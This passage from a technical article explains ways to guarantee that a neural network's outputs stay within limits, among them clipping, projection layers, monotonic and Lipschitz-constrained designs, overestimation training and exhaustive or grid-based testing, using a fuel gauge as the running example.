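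Grontas and colleagues tested Pinet on a much larger task, in which each answer consists of 1,000 numbers that must satisfy 500 equations and 500 inequalities while minimising an objective function. They accepted an answer if no constraint was off by more than 0.001 and its objective value was within 5% of a conventional solver's. Pinet met both conditions on the vast majority of test problems. On the harder, non-convex version, Pinet took 0.0063 seconds for one problem, and the solver took about ten seconds. For 1,024 problems together, Pinet took 0.28 seconds and the solver took nearly three hours.

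DC3 was even faster, but Grontas and colleagues judged its answers to the large problems too poor for any meaningful use. On small convex problems solved one at a time, the conventional solver took 0.0019 seconds and Pinet took 0.0055. A fuel gauge with one output needs none of these methods, since clipping that output takes two comparisons.

### Training against a limit

An engineer can add the limit after training, but training with it in place can give a much better fit. With a clip at zero, the simple gauge can use the line 1000x − 2000, which gives exactly 0, 0, 0 and 1,000 kg at the four readings. Without a clip, no straight line fits all four. Starting from 300x − 200, gradient descent with small enough steps reaches a perfect fit, because a negative raw output at an empty-tank reading no longer counts as an error.

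The same clip can also stop training. Suppose training starts from 100x − 400, which is negative at all four readings, so the gauge shows 0 each time. At the last reading, the display is 1,000 kg too low. But small changes in the weights don't change the clipped output, so the gradient is zero and training never adjusts the line.

A scaled sigmoid always has some slope, but near the limits it may be too small to be useful. With a range of 0 to 5,000 kg, the display changes by 1,250 kg per unit of z in the middle of the range, by about 10 kg at z = −6.2, and by 0.00001 kg at z = −20. Starting with raw outputs near the middle helps, though they may not stay there.

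With several outputs, projection onto a flat boundary removes only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary, so training can still move the output along it. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) describes HardNet's gradient as saturated at the boundary. The paper proposes a layer whose output responds, almost everywhere, to a small change of the raw output in any direction. This improves on a gradient of zero, but the response could still be too weak to train with, as a sigmoid's can be.

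*Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) addresses a different problem, the numerical errors and extra time involved in calculating gradients through a projection layer. It proposes a substitute derivative that requires less computation, and proves that Adam, a common training procedure, converges with it. All these difficulties affect how good the trained network is, not whether it stays within the limits.

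Adding the limit only after training avoids the gradient problem, and the projection proof shows that it can't increase the distance to a permitted target. Grontas and colleagues nevertheless advise against it, because they found that it can make training unstable or the results worse. This is consistent with the proof, because their networks have no correct outputs to match, only an objective function to minimise. Without limits, a network can lower the objective by leaving the permitted region. In a similar task in Min and Azizan's paper, the plain network reached an objective value of −27.4, far below the conventional solver's −14.3, but broke all 50 equations. The permitted answer nearest to such an output may have a high objective value. HardNet, which had the limits in place during training, reached −14.1 without violations.

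### Faults behind a clipped value

Suppose the gauge's network has a peak like the one in Fahlman's sketches and gives a raw output of 40,000 kg when the tank holds 200 kg. No crew would believe that figure for a 5,000 kg tank. With the clip, the gauge shows 5,000 kg, which looks like a full tank. The error has fallen from 39,800 kg to 4,800 kg, but it is much harder to notice.

In testing, too, the measured violation rate is zero with the clip in place, whatever the network does, so it can't be used to judge the network's quality. Testers can still judge it by recording the raw output alongside the clipped one. A raw output of −3 kg for an empty tank is harmless, but one of 40,000 kg points to a serious fault in the network or the sensors, and a run-time monitor can raise an alarm.

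Brosowsky and colleagues recommend built-in limits instead of a second program that watches the output and intervenes. The gauge is a good reason to have both. But monitoring is harder with ConstraintNet, because its raw numbers are not in kilograms and can legitimately become large when the right answer is close to a limit. Neither the clip nor an alarm on out-of-range values will catch a raw output of 2,500 kg for an empty tank, because that value is within range.

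## What can be built in when something is known about the target function?

Preventing the fuel gauge from showing 2,500 kg for an empty tank requires some knowledge of how the true quantity depends on the inputs. Engineers usually know something about this relationship. They may not have a formula for the mass of fuel in an odd-shaped tank, but they know that a higher fuel surface at the same attitude means more fuel.

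### Two tests for a whole box

Suppose a network's output never falls when one input rises and the others stay fixed. Take a box with lower limits a = (a₁, …, aₙ) and upper limits b = (b₁, …, bₙ), and let x be any point in it. Start at a and raise the inputs one at a time, a₁ to x₁, then a₂ to x₂, until the point is x. The output doesn't fall at any step, so f(a) ≤ f(x). Raising the inputs one at a time from x to b gives f(x) ≤ f(b) in the same way. Therefore

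f(a) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(b) for every x in the box.

Both corners belong to the box, so f(a) and f(b) are the exact lowest and highest outputs. Finding them takes two evaluations, however many inputs the network has. If the fuel gauge is monotonic in all five sensor readings, two tests of its fixed range replace 32 years of exhaustive testing.

Some outputs fall as an input rises. For example, a given depth of fuel has less mass when the fuel is warm than when it is cold. The proof still works if the engineer swaps the two limits for that input, so that the highest output occurs at the greatest depth and the lowest temperature. An input such as the tilt of the wing is harder, because it may raise the output in one part of its range and lower it in another. The proof then holds only for one tilt at a time, and the engineer has to cover the range of tilts by some other method.

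The oldest way to make a network monotonic is to forbid negative weights. If no weight is negative, a hidden unit's weighted sum can't fall when an input rises. The sigmoid and the ReLU never decrease, so the unit's output can't fall either, and the same holds in every later layer. Biases can have either sign. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) traces the idea to Archer and Wang in 1993, a year after the Usenet debate. To keep weights from going negative during training, the software can use the absolute value or the square of an unconstrained number as the weight, or reset a weight to zero whenever a training step makes it negative.

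In Armstrong's network, the pit depends on a first-layer weight of −40, which the sign rule does not allow. The corner proof excludes the pit more directly. The output is −0.0018 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so a non-decreasing network with those two outputs must give −0.0018 everywhere in between.

This proof concerns only the network, so it still holds if the engineer is wrong about the target, though the network will be less accurate. Suppose a full tank holds 5,000 kg of cold fuel or 4,800 kg of warm fuel, and the engineer mistakenly requires the displayed mass to rise with temperature. The best the network can do is ignore the temperature and show 4,900 kg. The display is then wrong by 100 kg in both cases, but it stays within the fixed range.

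### Getting past convex functions

If the hidden units are ReLUs, non-negative weights exclude not only pits but also every function that isn't convex. A function of one input is convex if its slope never decreases. The ReLU is convex, and so is any sum of convex functions with non-negative weights. Putting such a sum through another ReLU gives a convex function again. The network's output can therefore curve upwards but never level off after rising, however many units the network has.

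In many fuel tanks, the mass of fuel does level off as depth increases. Suppose a tank narrows towards the top and holds 0, 4,000 and 5,000 kg at depths of 0, 1 and 2 metres. A convex function's value at 1 metre can't exceed the average of its values at 0 and 2 metres. If its error is at most e at all three depths, then 4,000 − e ≤ (0 + e + 5,000 + e)/2, so e is at least 750 kg. More training data or a larger convex network can't reduce the largest error below 750 kg.

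Sigmoids avoid the problem because they curve both ways, but they are nearly flat at both ends, where training stalls. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, note that non-negative weights also mean the starting weights must be chosen more carefully. A network with bounded hidden units has a bounded output, so it can't continue a rising trend beyond the data, but this doesn't matter for a gauge with a fixed range.

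A min-max network, which Sill introduced in 1998, uses straight-line functions with non-negative weights instead. It sorts them into groups, takes the highest value in each group and outputs the lowest of these:

f(x) = minₖ maxⱼ (wₖⱼ · x + bₖⱼ).

The maximum or minimum of rising functions is itself a rising function, so f is monotonic. The minimum also lets the curve level off. For the narrowing tank, min(4,000h, 3,000 + 1,000h) gives exactly 0, 4,000 and 5,000 kg at depths h of 0, 1 and 2 metres. Mikulincer and Reichman, in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022), cite a proof that min-max networks can approximate every monotone function whose inputs lie between 0 and 1.

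Lattice models resemble the look-up tables of older aircraft software. *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) describes a lattice as a regular grid of stored values with linear interpolation between them. Within each cell, the slope in one direction is a weighted average of the differences between neighbouring stored values. If training keeps the stored values from decreasing in that direction, the slope cannot be negative. The output also stays between the smallest and largest stored values, as in any linearly interpolated table.

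A lattice with D inputs stores 2^D values even with only two grid points per input, so it gets large quickly. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) applied such lattices to problems with 5 to 16 inputs, or 32 to 65,536 stored values, and reported accuracy similar to that of a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees. Each input first passes through its own adjustable curve, which makes up for the coarse grid. Deep lattice networks combine many small lattices in layers to limit the number of stored values.

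Sartor and colleagues showed that ReLUs can work if they are paired with their mirror image, min(0, z), which levels off on the other side. Applying one after the other gives max(0, min(0, z) + 1), an S-shaped step that is 0 up to z = −1, climbs to 1 at z = 0 and stays there. They proved that four layers of non-negative weights, with the two kinds of unit in alternate layers, can approximate any monotonic function. Runje and Shankaranarayana had already mixed three kinds of unit in each layer in 2023, a design that *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises. The proof by Sartor and colleagues suggests that one of the three is unnecessary.

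Making every weight negative or zero also works. Across two layers the sign reversals cancel, so the output still rises with the input, but the ReLU between them acts as its mirror image, −ReLU(−x). Sartor and colleagues' final design doesn't restrict the weights. A positive weight multiplies σ(x), and a negative weight multiplies σ(−x), where σ is now any non-decreasing activation function. When x rises, σ(−x) can't rise, so its product with a negative weight, even one as large as −40, can't fall.

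They compared monotonic designs on several public data sets. The table gives results for predicting cars' fuel economy (seven inputs, three of them monotonic), heart disease (13 inputs, two monotonic) and reoffending in the COMPAS data set (13 inputs, four monotonic).

| Design | Fuel economy: mean squared error | Heart disease: accuracy | COMPAS: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep lattice network | 13.34 | 86% | 67.9% |
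| Min-max network | 10.14 | 75% | 67.8% |
| Sigmoids with non-negative weights | 10.31 | 89% | 69.3% |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana | 8.37 | 89% | 69.2% |
| Sartor and colleagues | 7.34 | 94% | 69.5% |

The choice of design clearly matters for fuel economy and heart disease but hardly matters for COMPAS. The comparison doesn't include a network without the monotonic restriction, so it can't show how the restriction affects performance. When the target function is monotonic, the restriction may well improve performance, because it excludes only wrong answers.

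*How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* encourages monotonicity with a training penalty wherever the slope has the wrong sign. It objects to the size of lattices and the step-like curves they can produce. But training applies the penalty only at some inputs, so the corner proof does not hold for the finished network.

### Armstrong's monotonic pieces

In 1992, Armstrong proposed dividing the input space into parts and forcing the function to be monotonic in each variable within each part. He thought this would be easy to do with his adaptive logic networks of AND and OR gates if the encoding of numbers changed. The version of atree then available encoded a number by a random walk, in which bits switch back and forth as the number rises. Armstrong wanted to replace these bits with thresholds, each equal to 1 if x is at least some value t and 0 otherwise.

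As x rises, a threshold bit can only switch from 0 to 1, so an AND or OR gate can't switch from 1 to 0, and the whole tree is monotonic. The AND of two bits is their minimum and the OR is their maximum, so Sill's network does with real numbers what Armstrong's trees do with bits.

Within each part, two corner tests bound every output, but the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which Armstrong did not discuss. Ten inputs, each divided in two, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 parts and 2,048 tests. Dividing each input into ten gives ten billion parts. That still requires far fewer tests than the grid of 1,000¹⁰ points that Armstrong used to show that testing was hopeless, and real targets may change direction only a few times.

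The engineer must also know where the target changes direction. If a peak lies inside a region where the design forces the output to rise, the network will flatten it. DeMers agreed that the approach can work and said that CART, a program for building decision trees, already did it. CART divides the inputs into boxes but gives a constant output in each, so it is monotonic there only in a trivial sense.

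### Averages of stored values

Platt's suggestion requires no knowledge of the target's direction. He started from the radial basis function network, in which each hidden unit has a centre and an output fⱼ(x) that is largest there and fades with distance. The usual network adds up these bumps, each multiplied by a weight wⱼ. Platt, following Moody and Darken, divided the sum by the total height of the bumps:

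output = Σⱼ wⱼ fⱼ(x) / Σⱼ fⱼ(x).

If no bump is ever negative, the fractions fⱼ(x)/Σfⱼ(x) are non-negative and add up to 1. The output is then a weighted average of the wⱼ, so it can't go above the highest or below the lowest. With several outputs, each wⱼ is a list of numbers, and the average lies in the convex hull of the wⱼ, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

Dividing by the sum of the bumps changes what the weights mean. Take two bumps, e^(−(x−c)²), centred at c = 0 and c = 1, both with a weight of 1. Their plain sum at x = 1/2 is 1.56, more than either weight, because the bumps overlap. Their average is 1. Platt described the weights in a plain sum as small contributions that accumulate towards the answer, and those in an average as stored memories of the answer. Because the output is an average of the weights, an engineer can keep it within a fixed range by keeping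 every weight within that range.

Bumps that drop to exactly zero at some distance give a better bound. Suppose there is one at every whole number, and each reaches zero at a distance of 0.9. For x between 0 and 1, only the bumps at 0 and 1 can be active, so the output lies between their two stored values. At x = 0 or x = 1 only one bump is active, so an ordinary test there shows its stored value. If both tests give −0.0018, the output is −0.0018 everywhere between them. A legitimate drop to −40 between x = 5 and x = 6 doesn't affect this bound, because the drop depends on other stored values. This avoids the problem with a fixed clip, where allowing −40 in one place allowed it everywhere.

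The bumps have to cover the whole input domain, because the formula divides zero by zero wherever none is active. Bell-shaped bumps that never reach zero avoid this, at least in exact arithmetic, but then every stored value has some influence everywhere, and the strict local bound is lost. Covering a domain with many inputs takes a huge number of local bumps, just as a table takes a huge number of entries. For example, ten centres along each of ten inputs makes ten billion bumps.

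Platt reported from experience, without measurements, that averaging makes smoother functions than adding. An average also tends to flatten peaks. If the target has a narrow peak between two centres, the network will miss it, and the guarantee will not reveal the error.

### A limit on how fast the output can change

During the 1992 debate, Armstrong suggested that buyers of networks might insist on a Lipschitz constant K. Stefan Rueger of the Technical University of Berlin replied that functions with such a constant are continuous, so existing results on approximating continuous functions already cover them. Thomas Breuel objected that a good approximation might still require far too many training examples. Armstrong agreed and called the outlook for such bounds bleak, though he didn't want to give up on them.

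Engineers can now build K into the architecture instead of calculating it afterwards. The constants of successive layers multiply, so if the first layer at most doubles distances and the second at most triples them, the network increases them at most sixfold. A stack of layers that each have a constant of 1 therefore never moves two points further apart, and multiplying its output by K gives a network with a constant of at most K.

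The ReLU already has a constant of 1, so the work lies in controlling the weights. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe three ways to do it:

- A penalty during training pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves all distances. In practice it gets only close, so the limit is not strict.
- A formula turns freely adjustable numbers into a permitted matrix. With two inputs, for example, training can choose any angle t and the layer rotates its input by t. No choice of t changes a distance.
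- The training procedure itself starts from orthogonal matrices and moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another.

With K = 1, the 40-deep pit is impossible. If the output is −0.0018 at x = 0 and x = 1, it can differ from that value by at most 0.5 at x = 1/2. That is still far larger than Armstrong's limit of 0.002. The bound is useful only if the target changes little between neighbouring test points.

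The restriction can also exclude functions that it should allow. Brau and colleagues explain that a plain stack of ReLU layers under this limit can't represent even the absolute value of x without reducing its slope. Units that sort their inputs by size avoid the problem, and so do ReLU layers with a direct connection that carries each layer's input past it. Researchers have proved that such networks can approximate any function with the same Lipschitz constant, but only for a single output. Attention layers, which current language models depend on, have no Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs.

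The best measurements of how much accuracy is lost come from picture classifiers. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with a built-in constant of 1. They counted the test pictures that each network labelled correctly and would provably still label correctly after any small change. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a network with 256 million weights labelled 85.0% of the pictures correctly, and 73.2% also had this proof. Adding artificially generated training pictures raised the figures to 88.2% and 79.2%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, a network with two billion weights reached 57.0% and 41.2%, while ordinary networks label well over 80% of the pictures correctly.

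These proofs cover only very small changes, up to a distance of 36/255 of the full brightness scale. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, this is about two-thirds of one brightness level each. Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for a distance of 1, which is about seven times as large. That network labelled 41.0% of the pictures correctly and had a proof for 22.4%.

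*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) combines a limit on the network's slope with monotonicity. The method keeps the slope in each input between −λ and λ, then adds λ times each input that should raise the output. The slopes in those inputs then lie between 0 and 2λ, so the engineer gets both the corner proof and a known limit on the slope. In Sartor and colleagues' comparison, this design had an error of 7.58 on the fuel-economy data, against 7.34 for their own. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so the extra limit seems to have little effect on accuracy in this task.

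Brau and colleagues stress that such a certificate proves that an output is stable, not that it is correct. A gauge that shows 2,500 kg for an empty tank will show nearly the same for an almost empty one. If K is too small for the real target, the limit causes errors. Suppose the true quantity rises by 1,000 kg over a tenth of a metre of depth, but the engineer set K at 5,000 kg per metre. The display can rise by only 500 kg over that distance, so it must be wrong by at least 250 kg at at least one end.

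### Staying close to an unknown target

Monotonic networks, averages and speed limits constrain the network, but they don't guarantee that its output stays close to the target. DeMers told Armstrong that nobody can ever guarantee a safe result without knowing something about the true function. His claim has a short proof if "safe" means within a tolerance of the true value, here 50 kg. Suppose engineers have measured the fuel at a million inputs and know nothing else about the target. At some other input, one function that fits all the measurements may give 1,000 kg and another 1,200 kg. No displayed value is within 50 kg of both, and the engineers can't tell from the data which function is true.

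For a fixed range, DeMers's claim is true only in a weak sense. A clipped gauge's output stays between 0 and 5,000 kg whatever the target function does, so the engineer needs to know only the limits. DeMers would probably have counted the limits as knowledge of the true function, since he pointed out Armstrong's assumption that "safe" meant bounded in a particular way, but knowing the limits is much less than knowing the function.

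Knowing more than the limits is useful even when the complete function is unknown. If the engineers also know that the fuel quantity rises with every input variable, and they have measured 980 kg at a point where every variable is lower than its current value and 1,040 kg at a point where every variable is higher, the true quantity lies between these two measurements. A display of 1,010 kg is then off by at most 30 kg.

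Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, turned this idea into a training method. They wanted a small network to replace a slow simulation whose result must never come out too low, such as the braking distance of a vehicle. They divide the input domain into boxes, each with a lowest corner y and a highest corner y′, and run the simulation g at every y′. Then they train a monotonic network f until f(y) ≥ g(y′) for every box. For any x in the box,

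f(x) ≥ f(y) ≥ g(y′) ≥ g(x).

The outer inequalities hold because f and g are monotonic, and a computer can check the middle one box by box. If the middle inequality fails in any box, the engineers enlarge the network and train it again.

The proof requires the network to overestimate the target function. For example, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared has a braking distance of v²/10 from speed v. For a box from 20 to 22 metres per second, the network has to output at least 48.4 metres at 20, where the true distance is 40. Halving the box lowers this requirement to 44.1 metres. Smaller boxes allow better accuracy, but halving every side of a box with six inputs produces 64 new boxes, and five rounds of halving produce over a billion. Gauffriau and colleagues limit the number of boxes by splitting only those in which the function still varies too much.

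The method was tested on an aircraft simulation with six inputs. The aircraft takes a certain action only if the computed value is below a threshold, so overestimates make it act less often but never when it shouldn't.

| Network | Typical error (root mean square) | Test cases overestimated | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.3 | 65.1% | no |
| Ordinary training on values raised by 300 | 302.6 | 100% | no |
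| Gauffriau and colleagues | 309.3 | 100% | yes |

The guaranteed network's error is almost a hundred times that of an ordinarily trained one, but most of the increase comes from adding a safety margin. An ordinary network with a margin of 300 also passed all its tests, and proving the guarantee instead of relying on those tests raised the error by only about 2%. Gauffriau and colleagues considered the accuracy acceptable for the application. The same method with the inequalities reversed gives a guaranteed underestimate, and the two networks together enclose the true value in an interval.

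In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) apply the corner argument to systems that change over time, such as traffic networks. They train a monotonic network to give a low value to every starting state and a high value to every unsafe one, then check that no step of the system can take the value from low to high. Because both the system and the network are monotonic, checks on the boundaries of finitely many cells cover all the states. The method certified an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables. Under assumptions about how the method divides the states into cells, the number of simulator runs grows only in proportion to the number of variables. The method requires every state above an unsafe one to be unsafe too, as when cars are added to a traffic jam.

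Alavi and colleagues point out that engineers can embed any system in a larger monotonic one by separating the influences that raise a value from those that lower it. Armstrong's network shows what this can cost. Replace its single input with two:

h(x, y) = 40 · σ(10 − 40y) + 40 · σ(40x − 30) − 40.

This function rises with x and falls with y, and it equals the original network when y = x. For inputs between 0 and 1, its minimum is h(0, 1) = −40 and its maximum is h(1, 0) = 39.996. The lower bound is almost exact, but the upper bound is far too high, because the network's true output never rises above −0.0018. Bounds found this way are valid but may be far too wide, because they include combinations that can't occur in the original network, such as x = 1 with y = 0.

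A false assumption is much more dangerous for an overestimate than for a fixed range. The last step of Gauffriau and colleagues' proof, g(y′) ≥ g(x), is a claim about the target. Suppose they assumed that braking distance always rises with tyre temperature, but the true distances are 50 metres with cold tyres, 40 with warm ones and 45 with hot ones. With a single box from cold to hot, the network would only have to predict at least 45 metres, so it could underestimate the cold case by 5 metres and still pass every check. Inspecting its weights wouldn't reveal the fault, because the network would be monotonic, as intended.

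Two measurements can refute the assumption if the output is lower where it should be higher. But no finite number of measurements can confirm it over a continuous domain, for the same reason that passing tests can't rule out an out-of-range output. The engineer has to derive the assumption from physics or from the formula inside the simulation.

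## How far can testing cover the whole input domain?

Exhaustive testing requires only that the output limits be specified, with no assumptions about how the target function behaves. Digital sensors can produce only a finite number of different inputs, so the difficulty is how many there are to test.

### Counting the inputs

If each of d inputs can take L values, there are L^d combinations to test. The table shows how long it takes to test them all at a billion tests a second.

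| Inputs | Number of tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Three 8-bit inputs | 2²⁴, or 17 million | 0.017 seconds |
| One 32-bit input | 2³², or 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| Five sensors with 1,000 readings each | 10¹⁵ | 12 days |
| Two 32-bit inputs | 2⁶⁴, or 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| Ten inputs with 1,000 levels each | 10³⁰ | 32 trillion years |
| A black-and-white picture of 32 by 32 dots | 2¹⁰²⁴, or 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 6 × 10²⁹¹ years |

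The last two examples are Armstrong's. More computers help only with the cases in the middle of the table. A million machines could test every combination of two 32-bit inputs in about five hours, but would still need 32 million years for ten inputs with 1,000 levels each.

A billion tests a second is realistic for a small network, but only with many processor cores. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, ran a network with five hidden layers of 50 units on 860,672 inputs in 0.384 seconds on a single core. That is about 2.2 million tests a second, so a billion a second would need about 450 cores.

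### Networks small enough to test completely

Jia and Rinard's networks choose manoeuvres for an aircraft that must avoid another. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. As 32-bit numbers, these would have 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. Jia and Rinard reduced that number by adding a step before the network that rounds each input to the nearest of a few permitted values: 32 distances, 41 values for each angle and 4 for each speed. The network can then receive only 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 combinations, in testing or in flight.

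One safety rule requires the network to advise a strong left turn when another aircraft is close by in a certain position, even if its previous advice was a weak right turn. Only 60 of the combinations fall under this rule, and checking them took 0.002 seconds. ReluVal, a program that analyses the weights, took 171 seconds for the larger of two networks. The comparison slightly favours testing, because ReluVal had to cover every unrounded input in the region, while testing covered only 60 points. But if the aircraft carries the rounded version, only those 60 points need checking.

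A complete test also measures accuracy exactly. The larger network gave the same advice as the table it was trained to imitate in 98.54% of the combinations. Its advice differed in the other 12,600 or so, and the tester can list all of them.

Rounding loses some accuracy. Suppose the fuel gauge rounds each of its five sensor readings to 256 levels. Testing all 2⁴⁰ combinations then takes 18 minutes at a billion per second. If one reading alone determined the mass, and the mass rose evenly from 0 to 5,000 kg, neighbouring levels would be about 20 kg apart and rounding would add an error of at most 10 kg. With 64 levels the test takes only a second, but the rounding error can reach 40 kg, which is most of a 50 kg tolerance.

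Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, checked networks whose weights a language model had written directly, without training. One of these does five arithmetic and logic operations on pairs of 8-bit numbers, and testing all 327,680 inputs took 4.5 seconds. Another chooses a route for a 32-bit internet address. It has 4.3 billion possible inputs, but they reduce to about a million patterns, which took 23 seconds. (A network that ignores 12 of its 32 input bits, for instance, needs only 2²⁰ tests.)

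Testing could even cover all 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit card numbers for a network that checks whether the last digit is consistent with the others. Each digit changes the sums that enter the hidden units, but many different numbers lead to the same sums, so the checking program went through the digits one at a time and tracked which sums were reachable. It had at most 145 cases to consider and took a tenth of a second. This shortcut depends on a regular structure that an ordinary trained network is unlikely to have.

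Even a test of every possible input may prove that the outputs stay in range only on the computer that ran it. Networks usually use single-precision arithmetic, which keeps 24 significant bits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. If a computer adds 1 to 16,777,216, the result rounds back to 16,777,216, and the same happens if it adds another 1. If it adds the two 1s first, the total is 16,777,218. Two processors that add up a hidden unit's inputs in different orders can therefore give slightly different outputs.

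Jia and Rinard recommend running the complete test on the same software and hardware as the finished product, or on an accurate simulation of it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead prove that the order of addition doesn't affect a sum if all its numbers are whole multiples of a common unit and their sizes add up to at most 2²⁴ of those units. Trained weights rarely meet this condition. For other weights, they calculate the largest possible rounding error, and the test result holds for any order of addition if the outputs stay within the limits by more than that error.

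Knowing that the list of possible inputs is finite may not help much if the list is too long to test. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that checking networks that calculate with short whole numbers against a broad class of specifications is PSPACE-hard. This means the problem is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably harder.

### Lambert's lookup table

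If every possible input can be listed, Lambert's objection that a lookup table could replace the network applies again. Armstrong replied that a table for 32 by 32 pictures would need 2¹⁰²⁴ entries, which "is not possible in this physical universe".

Lambert answered that nobody needs most of those entries. A table of 100,000 handwritten characters takes up about 12 megabytes and classifies all of them correctly. He agreed that the table would be virtually useless for new characters, which is why he wanted networks for such tasks. But he wrote that networks "have no future" where the inputs and outputs can be fully defined.

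He was right about very short lists. A table for three 8-bit inputs has 17 million entries, which fit easily on a phone, and nobody has to prove anything about the values in between. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly concede that a stand-alone rule is simpler to run as an ordinary program than as one of their networks. They see a use for the networks where the hardware runs only networks, or where an exact part has to work inside a larger learned model.

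The collision-avoidance system is a good counterexample to the general claim. Engineers had calculated the complete table, but at two gigabytes it was too big for the flight hardware, so they replaced it with forty-five small networks that took up 2.4 megabytes. A fully tested network makes sense for a table like this one, which is small enough to go through on a workstation but too big to store on the aircraft.

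The fuel gauge is a more extreme case. A table of its outputs for 10¹⁵ combinations of readings, at two bytes each, would fill two million gigabytes, while the network's 141 numbers fit into 564 bytes. A coarser table with interpolation, using 20 points per input and four bytes per entry, would take about 13 megabytes, which is still over 20,000 times the size of the network. A tester doesn't need this storage, because each output can be discarded once it has been checked.

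Lambert's argument also assumes that someone knows the right answers. To test a fixed range, the tester needs only the limits.

### Bounding the output between tests

When the list is too long, the tester can run the network on a grid of points and use a Lipschitz constant to cover the gaps. Suppose there is one input and the tests are a distance h apart. Any untested x is at most h/2 from the nearest test point t, and the output can change by at most K times that distance. If M is the largest tested value, then

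f(x) ≤ f(t) + K·h/2 ≤ M + K·h/2.

In the same way, the output can't fall below the smallest tested value minus K·h/2.

For Armstrong's network, which has a 40-deep pit between two whole numbers, the weights give an upper bound on K. The slope of the sigmoid is never more than 1/4. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) confirms this figure and corrects an earlier paper that gave 1. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by 40 or −40 before applying the sigmoid, and the output layer multiplies the result by 40, so each unit contributes a slope of at most 40 × 1/4 × 40 = 400. The constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, so K is at most 400 + 400 = 800.

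With tests at the whole numbers, h is 1 and the tested values are almost zero. The proven bound is therefore about ±400, ten times the depth of the pit. A tighter bound is available without any tests, because both sigmoids lie between 0 and 1 and so the formula's output must stay between −40 and 40.

To bring the margin K·h/2 down to 1, the tests must be 1/400 apart, or 401 tests between 0 and 1. These tests would find the pit. If a network with the same K passed them, its output could exceed the tested values by at most 1.

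With five inputs, a grid with the same spacing has 400⁵, or about 10¹³, points in each unit box. Testing them all takes nearly three hours at a billion tests a second. The margin also grows from 1 to 2.2, because the centre of a five-dimensional cell is √5 · h/2 from the nearest corner instead of h/2. Getting the margin back to 1 takes 56 times as many tests, or about a week.

Armstrong's own limit of 0.002 is much harder to prove. Suppose a network with K = 800 gives values within 0.001 of zero at every test. The margin is then at most 0.001, so the spacing has to be 1/400,000. Testing at that spacing is still easy with one input, but with five it takes at least 10²⁸ tests, which would take 320 billion years. As Armstrong expected, a finer grid soon becomes impractical.

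An even grid wastes many tests. Suppose a gauge's reading must not exceed 5,000 kg and K is 800 kg per unit of distance. A test that gives 1,000 kg rules out a violation within 5 units, but one that gives 4,900 kg rules it out only within an eighth of a unit. The tester can therefore space the tests widely where the output is low. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021) studies how few evaluations can certify the highest value of a function when each new test point may depend on earlier results. The method requires a valid K. According to the paper, people rarely know K exactly for a function they can only run. For a network, an upper limit on K can be calculated from the weights.

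The steepest slope between neighbouring test points is not a safe estimate of K. For Armstrong's network, tests at whole numbers would give a slope of 0.0018 and an invalid proof that the output stays within 0.003 of zero.

### Zakrzewski's procedure

Zakrzewski turned this idea into a complete procedure for a network that replaces a lookup table in aircraft software. The first part finds limits on the network's output:

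1. Divide each input's range into equal steps, which cuts the input domain into cells.
2. Run the network at every corner of every cell. With two inputs, 5 values of one and 4 of the other give 20 test points and 12 cells.
3. Calculate K from the weights.
4. For each cell, take the mean ȳ of the outputs at its corners. The output inside the cell lies between ȳ − K·D and ȳ + K·D, where D depends only on the size of the cell.
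5. Take the lowest of the lower bounds and the highest of the upper bounds over all cells. If they are too far apart, use smaller cells and repeat, keeping the outputs already calculated.

One of his formulas for K, in the notation used earlier for a network with one hidden layer, is

K = s · Σᵢ |wᵢ| · √(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ²),

where s is the steepest slope of the activation function. For Armstrong's network this gives 1/4 × (40 × 40 + 40 × 40) = 800, as before.

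The fourth step uses all the corners. Each corner limits the output at any point x in the cell to the corner's output plus K times its distance from x. Averaging these limits gives ȳ plus K times the mean distance from x to the corners. The largest possible mean distance is D, so the bound for the whole cell is ȳ + KD. With one input, D is h/2, and the bound is at least as good as the simple one because ȳ can't be higher than the larger of the two tested values. With five inputs, D is about 1.52h, but the nearest corner is never more than 1.12h away, so the simple bound is tighter if the corner outputs are nearly equal. An analyst can calculate both.

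Zakrzewski also suggests a separate K for each cell, since few hidden units reach their steepest slope inside any one small cell. This greatly improves the result for Armstrong's network. Between x = 2 and x = 3, both sigmoids are almost flat and K is less than 10⁻¹⁸, so the tests at 2 and 3 prove that the output stays practically at zero. The same holds between all other neighbouring whole numbers except 0 and 1, so only that interval needs finer testing. Even inside the pit, K is only about 0.15 for a cell from 0.5 to 0.5025.

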